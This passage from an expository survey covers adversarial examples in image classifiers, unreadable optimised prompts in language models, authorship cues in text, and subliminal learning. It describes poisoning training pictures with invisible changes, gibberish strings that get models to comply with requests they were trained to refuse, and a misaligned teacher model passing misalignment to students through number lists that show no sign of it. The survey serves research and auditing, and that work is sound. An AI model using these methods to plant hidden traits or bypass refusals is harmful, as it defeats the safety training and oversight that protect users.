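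### Learning from another network's mistakes

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the tiny changes were needed. He trained a ResNet-18 for two passes over the CIFAR-10 training pictures, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then had it label all 50,000 training pictures and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, leaving the pictures unaltered and using its wrong labels. A new network trained only on these scored 49.7% on ordinary test pictures, compared with 43.7% in the fixed-target experiment.

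Wallace explains both results as distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The wrong labels come from a trained network, so they contain information about what that network learned. He also trained a network to read handwritten digits and had it label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A second network trained only on those labelled pictures read 91.0% of handwritten digits correctly. On this view, the relabelled datasets let a new classifier partly reconstruct an old one, and the small changes to the pictures have no special role.

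Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new classifier must be copying the old one's features rather than its parameters, because their experiment worked across different architectures. Copied features would fail on new photographs unless they were useful there. They suggested that Wallace's half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". A new network would then learn that green goes with frogs, which is often true.

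Their best argument comes from Nakkiran's pictures. The labels on those pictures also match the attacked network's answers, so if matching answers were enough to reconstruct a network, training on the pictures should have worked too. That training failed, so the content of the changes to the pictures matters.

However, Wallace's result weakens the inference that a classifier must be using hidden features if it learns from labels that look absurd. It could be using something visible, such as a green background. The case for invisible features depends on the tight limit on how far the attacker could change each picture, and on the fixed targets that made the visible features mislead the classifier.

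In another of Wallace's examples, a network memorised random labels for 32 random points. A second network, trained only on adversarial examples for the first, reproduced 23 of the 32 labels. Distillation can evidently pass on memorised labels even when there is no real pattern to learn. But Wallace tested the second network on the same points the first had memorised, while Ilyas and colleagues tested theirs on new photographs, where memorised labels would not have helped.

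### Features that help only some kinds of training

All of these networks learned from labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a feature is a shortcut if it helps only when networks learn from labels, and that a truly useful feature should also help under other kinds of training.

Li and colleagues tested this on the pictures filtered by a standard network, which mostly look mislabelled but still train a classifier well. They trained networks on these pictures with four methods. Ordinary supervised learning uses the labels, while the other three methods are self-supervised and use only the pictures. Contrastive learning trains a network to produce similar activations for two altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove added noise. The researchers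 then trained a linear classifier on each network's activations and tested it on ordinary pictures. They divided its accuracy by what the same method achieved with the original training pictures, and called the result relative usefulness.

On CIFAR-10, the lowest relative usefulness across the four methods was 0.307 for the non-robust pictures and 0.791 for pictures filtered by a robust network. The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The non-robust and robust pictures scored 0.645 and 0.880 under supervised learning, 0.141 and 0.861 under diffusion, and 0.074 and 0.775 under contrastive learning.

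Adversarial examples followed the same pattern. Those made for a supervised ResNet-50 transferred well to supervised networks of other architectures but poorly to networks trained by another method, even those with the same architecture.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are not really useful. This follows from their definition, which rates a feature by its performance under the worst method. A self-supervised network never sees the labels, so its training does little to preserve a faint pattern that is useful mainly for predicting them. In these pictures, the visible content is also much stronger than the faint pattern and has nothing to do with the label. The supervised score of 0.645 shows that the pattern was there to be learned, so a low self-supervised score means that the network discarded it.

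The results still limit the sense in which these features belong to the data, because the training objective helps determine which of the data's many predictive patterns a network uses. Engstrom and colleagues allowed for this in 2019, writing that a dataset can contain such features without every model learning them.

### Small parts of visible patterns

None of this shows what the fragile features respond to. They could be artefacts of the dataset, unrelated to anything people see in a picture. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose that many fragile features respond to small parts of visible patterns. For example, the texture of a dog's nose helps to predict "dog" and is part of a recognisable face, but people wouldn't recognise the texture on its own. They call such features entangled with robust ones.

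To test the idea, they trained classifiers on relabelled pictures, in which non-robust features predict the label. They then tested the classifiers on pictures filtered by a robust network, in which only robust features should still predict the label. If the non-robust features were separate artefacts, the filter would have made them useless, and the classifiers should have done no better than guessing.

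With random targets, the classifier scored between 21.4% and 23.4% on filtered CIFAR-10 pictures, depending on how robust the filtering network was. Leakage might explain these scores. With fixed targets, where leakage cannot help, the classifier scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. But the visible features should have lowered its score well below 10%, so something else must have raised it. The result was clearer on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where the fixed-target classifier scored between 21.8% and 24.4%, compared with about 11% expected from guessing.

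The filter is the weak point, because any non-robust features it leaves in the pictures would raise the scores even without entanglement. Crawford and colleagues suggest that such features remain because robust features are partly built out of non-robust ones, so no filter can cleanly separate the two. Springer and colleagues proposed something similar, and this experiment can't easily distinguish leftover features from entanglement.

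If the entanglement is real, many fragile features are closer to human concepts than they seem. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) goes further and proposes that the perturbations themselves contain features that people can identify, which would partly explain why classifiers learn from relabelled pictures. Such a feature would still be invisible in the photograph, but people could recognise it if they saw it alone and magnified, and could then name and explain it.

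Springer and colleagues also measured how much networks share features. A standard ResNet-50 scored 58.3% on test pictures filtered by another standard ResNet-50, but 79.9% when the filtering network had received adversarial training with a very small budget of 1/16. Standard networks thus seem to share more features with a slightly robust network than with one another. Similarly, attacks aimed at a particular wrong label rarely transferred when made on a standard network, but did so far more often when made on a slightly robust one.

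### Superposition

Another account attributes the fragility to how a network stores its features. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can hold more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. This works because most features are absent from any given input, so overlapping ones rarely interfere.

Suppose that a crowded layer has one direction for wheels and another for feathers, and that in the plane containing both, the arrows are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A picture with wheels at strength 1 and no feathers gives the activation (1, 0). Projecting it onto the feather arrow gives 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, a reading of feathers where there are none. In general, the reading for feature j is

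reading of j = a_j + sum over other features i of a_i · (v_i · v_j),

where a_i is the strength of feature i, and v_i · v_j is the overlap between the two directions. The sum is the interference.

Training can suppress false readings by making the network ignore any value below, say, 0.7. But an attacker can pass that threshold by raising the wheel feature to 1.5, which gives a feather reading of 0.9. Spreading the attack across many features usually requires a smaller change to the input. If the feather direction overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, raising each of those by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 to the feather reading, although each contributes only 0.02. The 100 weak numbers add up in a similar way, but each of them did predict the label, whereas these 50 features need not have anything to do with feathers.

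Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that interference is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. They first tested this on toy networks that compress 100 input numbers into 20 and then try to reconstruct all 100. When few of the inputs are active at once, such a network learns to store more than 20 of them. They trained 30 of these networks, varying the share of active inputs from 100% down to 10%. The more features a network stored per dimension, the more damage an attack could do, except that the damage dipped where the network stored its features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

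Adversarial training, in turn, reduced superposition in the toy networks. In one pair that Gorton and Lewis compared closely, the average overlap was twice as large in the standard network as in the robust one.

Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real image network, so the experiments on a ResNet-18 used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation as a sum of a few entries from it. The reconstruction should be less accurate if many features are packed into the layer. For a given number of entries, it was more accurate for networks that had received stronger adversarial training. Adversarial examples also activated 1.1 times as many entries as ordinary pictures early in the network, and 2 to 4 times as many after its third block.

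These findings fit the superposition account, but most of them also fit the older one. A network that has learned to ignore fragile features has fewer features to store, so its activations should be easier to rewrite whether or not interference had made it vulnerable. Researchers could distinguish the two accounts by reducing superposition in a real network and seeing whether the network becomes robust, but Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to do this.

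The 2019 results are also hard to explain by interference alone. Gorton and Lewis suggest that classifiers learn from relabelled pictures because the changes contain interfering combinations of useful circuits. But if an attack produces "cat" by slightly activating 50 features unrelated to cats, a new classifier would learn to associate those features with the label "cat", which would not help it to recognise real cats unless they also activated the same features. That would require the new network to arrange its directions in much the same way as the old one.

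Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give a reason why an attack on one network might also work on another. Training tends to keep features that often occur together from interfering, so correlations in the data constrain how a network arranges its feature directions. They tested this on small networks that had to fit seven classes into two dimensions. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starts arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

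In real image classifiers, the effect depends on how many dimensions the network has for representing its classes. Stevinson and colleagues made vision transformers, a common type of image network, pass everything through a narrow layer before the final answer. They then compared the overlaps between class directions with how attacks shifted the scores of classes that were neither the original nor the target. With two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the correlation was 0.89, but the network classified only 58.7% of ordinary pictures correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. Overlap among class directions therefore explains little about attacks on the more accurate network. Earlier layers might still represent more features than they have dimensions, and researchers disagreed in 2026 about how common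 this superposition is. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

### How many adversarial examples are bugs?

Features and bugs both exist, and in January 2026 Crawford and colleagues proposed a way to measure how often attacks use each. They train four more networks with the same architecture and data as the attacked network but different random starts. They average the four networks' outputs for the original picture and for the altered one, then divide the difference between the two averages by the typical difference between real pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the alteration affects the other networks about as much as replacing one real object with another would. A score near 0 means that it affects almost only the attacked network, and they call such a case an adversarial bug.

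The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, counting only attacks that succeeded.

| Training of the attacked network | L-infinity budget | Accuracy under attack | Scores below 0.01 | Scores below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| Standard | 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
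| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 7.5% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 3.5% |

Among the weakest attacks on a standard network, between a quarter and two-thirds of the successes are bugs, depending on the cutoff between bugs and features. At 8/255, a common budget, almost none are. Bugs seem to need smaller changes than features do, but an ordinary attack mostly alters features once its budget is large enough.

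Two further experiments suggest that the measure reflects a real difference. Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations, flips and colour shifts to adversarial pictures. Ordinary adversarial pictures kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for pictures made by Nakkiran's method, 85.7% of which went back to the correct label.

The other experiment used sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly. At a budget of 1/255, it cut the share of examples scoring below 0.01 from 23.1% to 0.5%. But the average L2 size of the change needed to alter features stayed at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61. If bugs and features were a single weakness, a method that reduced one should have had more effect on the other.

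Li and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on pictures filtered by a robust network resist strong attacks poorly, and inferred that fragile features in the data cannot be the only weakness. Crawford and colleagues applied the measure to successful attacks on such a classifier at 8/255, and only 1.6% scored below 0.01. Most of the classifier's failures came from non-robust features it had relearned from the filtered pictures.

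However, the measure actually separates weaknesses that networks share from weaknesses found in only one network. Crawford and colleagues treat the shared weaknesses as properties of the data. If Stevinson and colleagues are right, networks can also share a weakness because the same data led them to crowd their directions in the same way. Such a weakness would score near 1 even if the attack had altered no pattern that predicts the target. The five networks also had the same architecture and training method, and the findings of Li and colleagues suggest that a different training method would have changed the result.

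### What an auditor can carry from one network to the next

An auditor who checks a series of models needs to know whether a weakness will recur more than where it comes from. A predictive pattern in the data is worth recording because the next network trained on similar data will probably use it too, and retraining from a new random start will not remove it. To test whether two networks share a weakness, the auditor can make altered inputs using one and try them on the other.

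Anyone who controls the training data can also exploit such patterns. Nakkiran pointed out that the fixed-target result implies an attack in which every training picture keeps its correct label but receives an invisible change. By his calculation, a classifier trained on these pictures would give a wrong label of the attacker's choosing 43.7% of the time. An auditor who only looked through the pictures and labels would find nothing wrong.

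A list of one network's bugs is nearly useless for auditing the next. Bugs are at least easy to recognise in small image classifiers, where an auditor can train four more copies or crop and rotate the picture. Training extra copies is far less practical when the model is expensive to train.

How widely networks share a weakness depends on how they were trained. Li and colleagues' results suggest that auditing a supervised classifier reveals little about the weak points of one trained without labels. Adversarial training, however, seems to make networks more alike. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared classifiers by which parts of the input they were sensitive to under attack. The similarity was near zero between standard classifiers, and between standard and robust ones, but consistently positive among robust ones, even when their architectures differed.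 Simple attacks also transferred better within the robust group. These results are in tension with the 52% to 82% transfer that Nakkiran measured between standard networks, though his networks all had the same design. An auditor should therefore test whether a weakness transfers between the specific networks involved.

Superposition complicates audits that look inside a model. Stevinson and colleagues proved for their linear networks that if one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, the same change to the input is the best attack on both. But if the feather direction is (1, 0) in one network and (0, 1) in the other, an auditor who copied it across would be measuring something else. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that in larger models, attacks on the input could transfer between models, but attacks that changed activations directly did not, unless the models'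 internal geometries were already closely aligned. An auditor can therefore reuse the altered pictures on the next model, but has to locate the internal feature that responds to them in that model.

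## Do language models respond to patterns in text that people cannot read?

An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph without changing what people see in it, but can't do the same with text, because a language model receives text as tokens from a fixed list, and no token lies partway between "cat" and "dog". A reader can see any change to the tokens, apart from tricks such as look-alike characters.

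It is also unclear what counts as a small change to a text. The number of changed tokens is a poor measure, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a thorough rewrite can preserve it. A better counterpart to the attacker's budget is the set of rewrites that keep the meaning for a reader. A useful feature of a text is then non-robust if such a rewrite can break or reverse its link with the label. For example, a habit of leaving out the comma before "and" in a list helps identify a writer, but an editor can add the commas without changing the meaning.

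In text, the counterpart to an invisible feature has to be defined more weakly, as a pattern that predictably changes a model's output for no reason a reader can see. Strings of gibberish are the best-known candidates, but irrelevant instructions and ordinary habits of style fit this definition at least as well.

### Gibberish that works like an ordinary prompt

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, compared prompts written by people with five-token prompts found by a search program. In one task, the model had to name the continent [Y] that a place [X] belongs to, and the prompt "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]" did worse than "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]". Over 24 such tasks, the larger of two small models answered 28.8% of questions correctly with the human prompts and 46.1% with the machine-made ones. The program had an advantage because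 it had tuned its prompts on up to 1,000 examples per task. Accuracy rose to 58.0% when the program could replace the tokens with any lists of numbers, which correspond to no text.

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for gibberish that has the same effect as a particular readable prompt. They sampled 100 answers to the readable prompt, then searched for another prompt that made those answers as likely as possible. Since tokens are discrete, the search could not adjust the prompt gradually. It swapped one token at a time and kept the swaps that helped. The distance between the original prompt p\* and its twin p is

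average over answers d to p\* of [ log P(d | p\*) − log P(d | p) ],

where P(d | p) is the probability that the model gives answer d to prompt p. The distance is zero if the two prompts make every answer equally likely.

A nearly unreadable prompt can closely match another prompt's effect. For "Describe the star formation process", the search found a string of broken words ending in "of stars efect", at a distance of 4.4. GPT-4, guessing the prompt from the answers alone, suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", at a distance of 16.3. With natural logarithms, these distances mean that a typical answer to the original prompt is about 80 times less likely under the broken string and about 12 million times less likely under GPT-4's question. The search minimised this distance directly and GPT-4 did not, so we can learn little about GPT-4 from the comparison.

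Searches that started from GPT-4's guess beat that guess 92% of the time, compared with only 54% for searches that started from arbitrary tokens. Many of the successful twins therefore began as readable sentences, and some still contain long pieces of them. Other unreadable strings can make a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse for safety reasons.

### Unnatural languages

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, borrowed the title and the argument of Ilyas and colleagues. They searched for strings that look like noise to people but let a model recover a particular sentence. The search starts by shuffling the sentence's words and inserting special characters. Each round generates many candidates that differ from the current string by one token, and keeps the one that makes two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, most likely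 to reproduce the original sentence when asked to translate the string into natural language.

Duan and colleagues tested the strings by giving models an unreadable passage followed by a question in plain English. One set of 100 passages contained invented facts about fictional companies and people, so that models could not answer from memory. Another contained 100 easy arithmetic problems. The table gives average accuracy for five models, including GPT-4o, that were not used in the search.

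| Passage | Invented facts | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with special characters | 54% | 27% |
| Unnatural string | 80% | 54% |

The search evidently added something that the shuffled words lacked, and this helped models other than the two used to find the strings. Duan and colleagues also tested a version of each problem that kept only the most influential 70% of its tokens, in their original order. Llama-3-70B solved 24% of these problems and 75% of the unnatural ones. But this is a weak control, because the shortened problem they print as an example is missing one of its numbers and cannot be solved without it.

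Duan and colleagues also used the strings for training. They started with LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, which developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. They shortened the instructions and replaced them with unnatural versions, but left the answers readable. They then compared models trained on this set with models trained on the readable one, using length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another model judges which of two answers is better, with a correction for length. The models trained on unnatural instructions won 49.78%, 47.13% and 52.22% of comparisons, an average of 49.71%, where 50% means a tie.

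The models learned much of what they did from the answers in their training data, so this result does not mean that they learned as much from gibberish instructions as from English ones. The next table shows overall scores on MixEval, a collection of questions with known answers, including scores for models trained with random tokens or nothing in place of the instructions.

| Instructions used in training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
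|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
| Unnatural | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| None | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |

The two smaller models lost only two to four points without any instructions. The largest model scored nearly 12 points higher with unnatural instructions than with none, which is better evidence that the strings carried usable information.

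That information may lie mostly in words that people can read. The unnatural version of a problem about starfish is full of code fragments and broken words, but it still contains "starfish", "seastar", "collected" and all three numbers. When Duan and colleagues removed tokens one at a time, those from the original sentence tended to matter most. The strings worked much worse when the search was barred from using such tokens. They did not ask people to answer the same questions, and a patient reader might well solve the starfish problem.

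One of their results is harder to explain by leftover keywords. Models trained on unnatural arithmetic problems solved 31.8% of new unnatural problems, while models trained on the readable versions solved 20.6%. The unnatural problems must share some regularity that models can learn in training. It may simply be which kinds of noise can be ignored, but nobody has described it.

### Taking the gibberish apart

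Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, tried to explain such prompts. They studied 208 ten-token prompts that each made the model Pythia-6.9B produce exactly the same continuation as a readable prompt. In 73.2% of the prompts, they could delete at least one token without changing the continuation. They could almost never delete the last token, which usually led naturally into the text that followed.

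The remaining tokens were a mixture of keywords and fillers. Only a few related words could replace a keyword, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Many unrelated tokens could replace a filler, but deleting it changed the output. Some replacements had effects that a person could predict. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in one string of gibberish, the continuation changed from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada".

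Readable prompts behaved in much the same way. On average, Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete 61% of a readable prompt's tokens without changing the continuation, often leaving something close to a telegram. The gibberish therefore seems to exploit the way models process all text, including their heavy reliance on a few words and on the last token. But this explanation is incomplete. Nearly every prompt stopped working when the tokens before the last one were shuffled, so the prompts are not just unordered keywords. It is also unclear why a filler token is needed when so many others could replace it.

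The four researchers also marked which tokens looked important. The marked tokens had a median of 2 working substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest, so the researchers did better than guessing. But they could see the model's output. A concept should also let people predict what a new string will do, and this experiment didn't test that.

### Layer by layer

Language models may process gibberish through different internal steps from ordinary language. Kervadec and colleagues measured how far two prompts activate the same neurons, on a scale from 0 to 100. Pairs of the same type scored between 33 and 66, while pairs of different types scored between 13 and 26. The researchers suggested that the models had accidentally developed a distinct pathway for unnatural input.

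In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) studied unreadable prompts in 17 models with up to 3 billion parameters. At each layer, they trained a probe on the activation of the last token. The probe distinguished unreadable prompts from their readable counterparts with high accuracy, even when it used only a few of the activation's numbers. They then set the numbers that best separated the two kinds of prompt to zero, to test whether the unreadable prompts depended on them. If the models processed unreadable prompts through a separate pathway, this should have disrupted those prompts more than the readable ones, but in most layers it affected both about equally.

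To see how the answer forms, they applied the model's final step to the activation at every layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. In models trained as assistants, the predictions for a prompt and its twin were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. In models without that training, the predictions tended to diverge earlier but also converged at the end.

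An auditor could use a probe to flag machine-made gibberish before the model answers. The probe would not show why the gibberish works, and the layers where the gibberish and readable prompts differ most are not where the model produces the answer they share.

### Readable prompts that seem irrelevant

In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for fluent instructions, which look less suspicious than gibberish. The instructions were built around a persona, a ritual or a tone of voice, and had no apparent connection to the task. One model wrote the candidates, a filter rejected any that used words related to the task, and the search repeatedly revised those that worked best. On seven sets of questions, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% with these prompts, compared with 68.0% with prompts that another program had optimised for each task and 60.1% with the best standard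 prompting technique.

Some of the irrelevant prompts steered models towards a particular answer. With such prompts, OLMo-3-7B chose option A on 73.7% of one set of science questions, compared with 24.4% when it was told outright to pick the first answer. Irrelevant prompts were less effective at making Qwen3.5-27B always answer with a prime number. They worked 15.4% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a plain order.

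These prompts come close to working for no visible reason, but it is doubtful that the reason is hidden. Batorski and colleagues steered a model to option A with prompts about coming first, and a reader who knew the goal might have spotted the hint. When they replaced the prompts with gibberish, the share of A answers from Qwen3.5-27B on a set of difficult science questions fell from 99.7% to 56.7%, so the readable theme seems to have mattered. Accuracy did not fall in the same way; it was 54.4% with the fluent prompts and 55.2% with gibberish. Both kinds of prompt told the model how to format its answer, which may explain part of the gain in accuracy. The researchers checked for irrelevance with lists of forbidden words and a similarity score, but did not ask people what they thought the prompts would do.

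### Cues in ordinary writing

Text that nobody has optimised is the most natural place to look for unnoticed patterns. Different language models write differently enough for a classifier to tell them apart. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on 10,000 texts from each model reached accuracies of up to 99% for many combinations of models. Models are harder to tell apart when they are closely related, with 59.8% accuracy across one family, or when they only polish someone else's text. In *Beyond Via* (2026), classifiers identified which of two models had polished a scientific abstract about 80% to 90% of the time, and which of four about 60% of the time, where guessing would score 25%.

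At least some of these cues are easy to name. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) recognised machine-written text using only counts of words, characters and parts of speech, and *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) lists words that are typical of each model. Human authors leave similar traces. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a separate small model on the works of each of eight authors. The model trained on an author's works always predicted a new text by that author better than the other models did. The method still detected differences between authors from function words alone, such as "the" and "of", which readers rarely notice, but it worked less well than with complete texts.

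General-purpose chatbots can now identify a text's author without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55.4% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a machine learning conference. The reviews were written by 3,342 people and had never been made public.

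Content explains some of the model's ability to identify authors. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to name researchers likely to work on the topic of a new paper. It named one of the paper's authors for 12% of papers when given five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When asked to name an author from the full text, it succeeded for 76%. The full text contains more content as well as more style, so the difference does not measure style alone.

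Rewriting is a better test, and is the text equivalent of attacking a non-robust feature. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the author's style but keep the meaning. On a smaller set of private reviews, the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and Argon at identifying the author fell from about 41% to about 15%. On scientific papers, Opus 5.5 fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%. This suggests that most of the cues that identified reviewers were non-robust, while most of the cues in scientific papers survived rewriting.

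The models also listed their reasons, many of which a reader can check. They associated GPT models with a missing comma before "and", Claude with spaces around dashes, and Gemini with a mix of curly and straight quotation marks. But a listed reason may not have determined the answer. In 9.5% of its explanations for human-written texts, Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text predated modern chatbots. Yet when Desai and colleagues replaced every year in 190 texts with 2026, at most four of its verdicts changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt.

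Less is known about whether models can infer a writer's traits than about whether they can identify the writer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on three short answers about happiness and found severe errors in their estimates of the writers' ages. Three texts on one topic are too few to show how often such errors happen. The paper also has no human baseline, so people might have done just as badly.

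The more successful results have the same gap. The studies on identifying authors and models compare a program's accuracy with chance or with other programs, not with the accuracy of people reading the same passages. They show that the text contains cues, but not that attentive readers would miss them.

### How close is the parallel with images?

Stylistic cues are useful on natural data, since they occur in ordinary text and predict who wrote it. The evidence from gibberish is weaker than the evidence from images. In the fixed-target image experiment, the visible features pointed to the wrong labels, whereas in Duan and colleagues' training set the answers fit the instructions, which still contain readable keywords. A comparable test would need text whose readable words point to one answer while the rest of the string points to another.

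Even when patterns in writing style are useful for prediction, they may not affect everything a model does. For example, a chatbot that can identify an author from punctuation may not give different advice when a user's punctuation changes.

Some of the gibberish transfers between models about as well as adversarial pictures do. Melamed and colleagues tried 100 twins made for Vicuna-7B on other models and had GPT-4 grade the answers. On Vicuna-7B, 71 earned the top grade, compared with 75 on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku. In images, transfer suggests that networks have learned the same hidden patterns. A simpler explanation for the twins is that all of these models have learned what words like "stars" mean. Batorski and colleagues' irrelevant prompts have less of this shared content, and they generally transferred poorly, even between tasks. OLMo-3-7B scored 14.2% on school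 arithmetic with a prompt found on medical questions, and 89.7% with one found for arithmetic.

Style can also spread from one model to another through training. Three of the models that Desai and colleagues tested attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. This fits Anthropic's report that Moonshot had trained on Claude's outputs. Unlike this visible resemblance, some traits pass through data with no sign of them.

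Text differs most from images in whether people can perceive the patterns. An altered photograph looks normal, but readers can tell at once that gibberish is odd. Stylistic cues are easy to miss, but people can see them once they are pointed out. Most patterns found in text are therefore unnoticed rather than invisible, and many already have names. The best candidates for features without a name are the fillers that a prompt needs in order to work and whatever models learned from the unnatural arithmetic problems. No serious attempt to explain either one has failed so far.

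## Can a behaviour be taught through data that show no sign of it?

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that lists of numbers can carry a preference from one language model to another. Such lists give a reader even less to notice than gibberish or a missing comma. They told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on the lists, meaning that they trained a finished model a little further on them. Afterwards, the second model named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before.

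In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait of its teacher from data that have no visible connection with the trait. *Nature* published the work describing this effect in April 2026. Researchers still disagree about how it happens, particularly about whether the data contain a pattern that any model could learn from or one that only a near-copy of the teacher can use.

### Owls in number lists

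The experiment runs as follows:

1. Give a copy of a model a trait. This copy is the teacher. The simplest way is a system prompt, an instruction that the model receives before every conversation, saying that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. Fine-tuning the copy also works.
2. Ask the teacher to continue short lists of random numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
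4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining answers, without the system prompt about owls.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal in many different ways.

When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The figure was 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite, so training on numbers does not produce the preference by itself.

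Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher, one that gives harmful answers to ordinary questions. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still became misaligned. In other versions, the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning for mathematics problems. They kept only the reasoning that reached the correct answer and showed no sign of misalignment. Students of the misaligned teacher became misaligned, but students of aligned teachers did not. The comparison with aligned teachers is important because fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training.

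Cloud and colleagues found no reliable way to detect the hidden trait in the examples. They read many of the examples themselves, asked language models to classify them, and put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait from reading them. The researchers are a small and unrepresentative sample of readers, but they knew which trait to look for.

The effect also mostly disappears when teacher and student are different models. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not affect a student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, ran a stricter test within one model family. They made a cat-loving teacher from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and trained students of five sizes on its numbers.

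| Student | Names the cat before training | Names the cat after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| 3 billion | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| 7 billion (same model as the teacher) | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| 14 billion | 1.4% | 2.1% |

### Why a shared start matters

A much smaller network shows the effect more clearly. Cloud and colleagues used a handwritten-digit classifier with ten ordinary outputs, one per digit, and a few spare outputs that stand for nothing. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) describes the set-up. The teacher trains on digits using only the ten ordinary outputs. The student starts from the same random parameters as the teacher did and trains only to match the teacher's spare outputs on pictures of random noise, so it never sees a digit or a digit label. With three spare outputs,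 the student still classified more than 50% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

The two sets of outputs share the layers before them, which is enough to pass the skill on. Suppose a network computes one hidden number, w times its input. Its task output equals the hidden number, and its spare output is twice that number. Teacher and student both start with w = 1. Training on the task moves the teacher's w to 1.5, so for an input of 1 its spare output rises from 2 to 3. A student that adjusts w to match this spare output must also end at 1.5, so its task output matches the teacher's too. But if the student's spare output had started as −2 times the hidden number, it would need w = −1.5 to give 3, and its task output would have the wrong sign.

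Cloud and colleagues proved a general theorem along these lines. Let θ₀ be the parameters that both networks start from, and let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher. Let J be the table of how fast each output changes with each parameter, for some input. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small step of gradient descent, the basic method of lowering the loss, then changes the student's parameters by

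η · JᵀJΔ,

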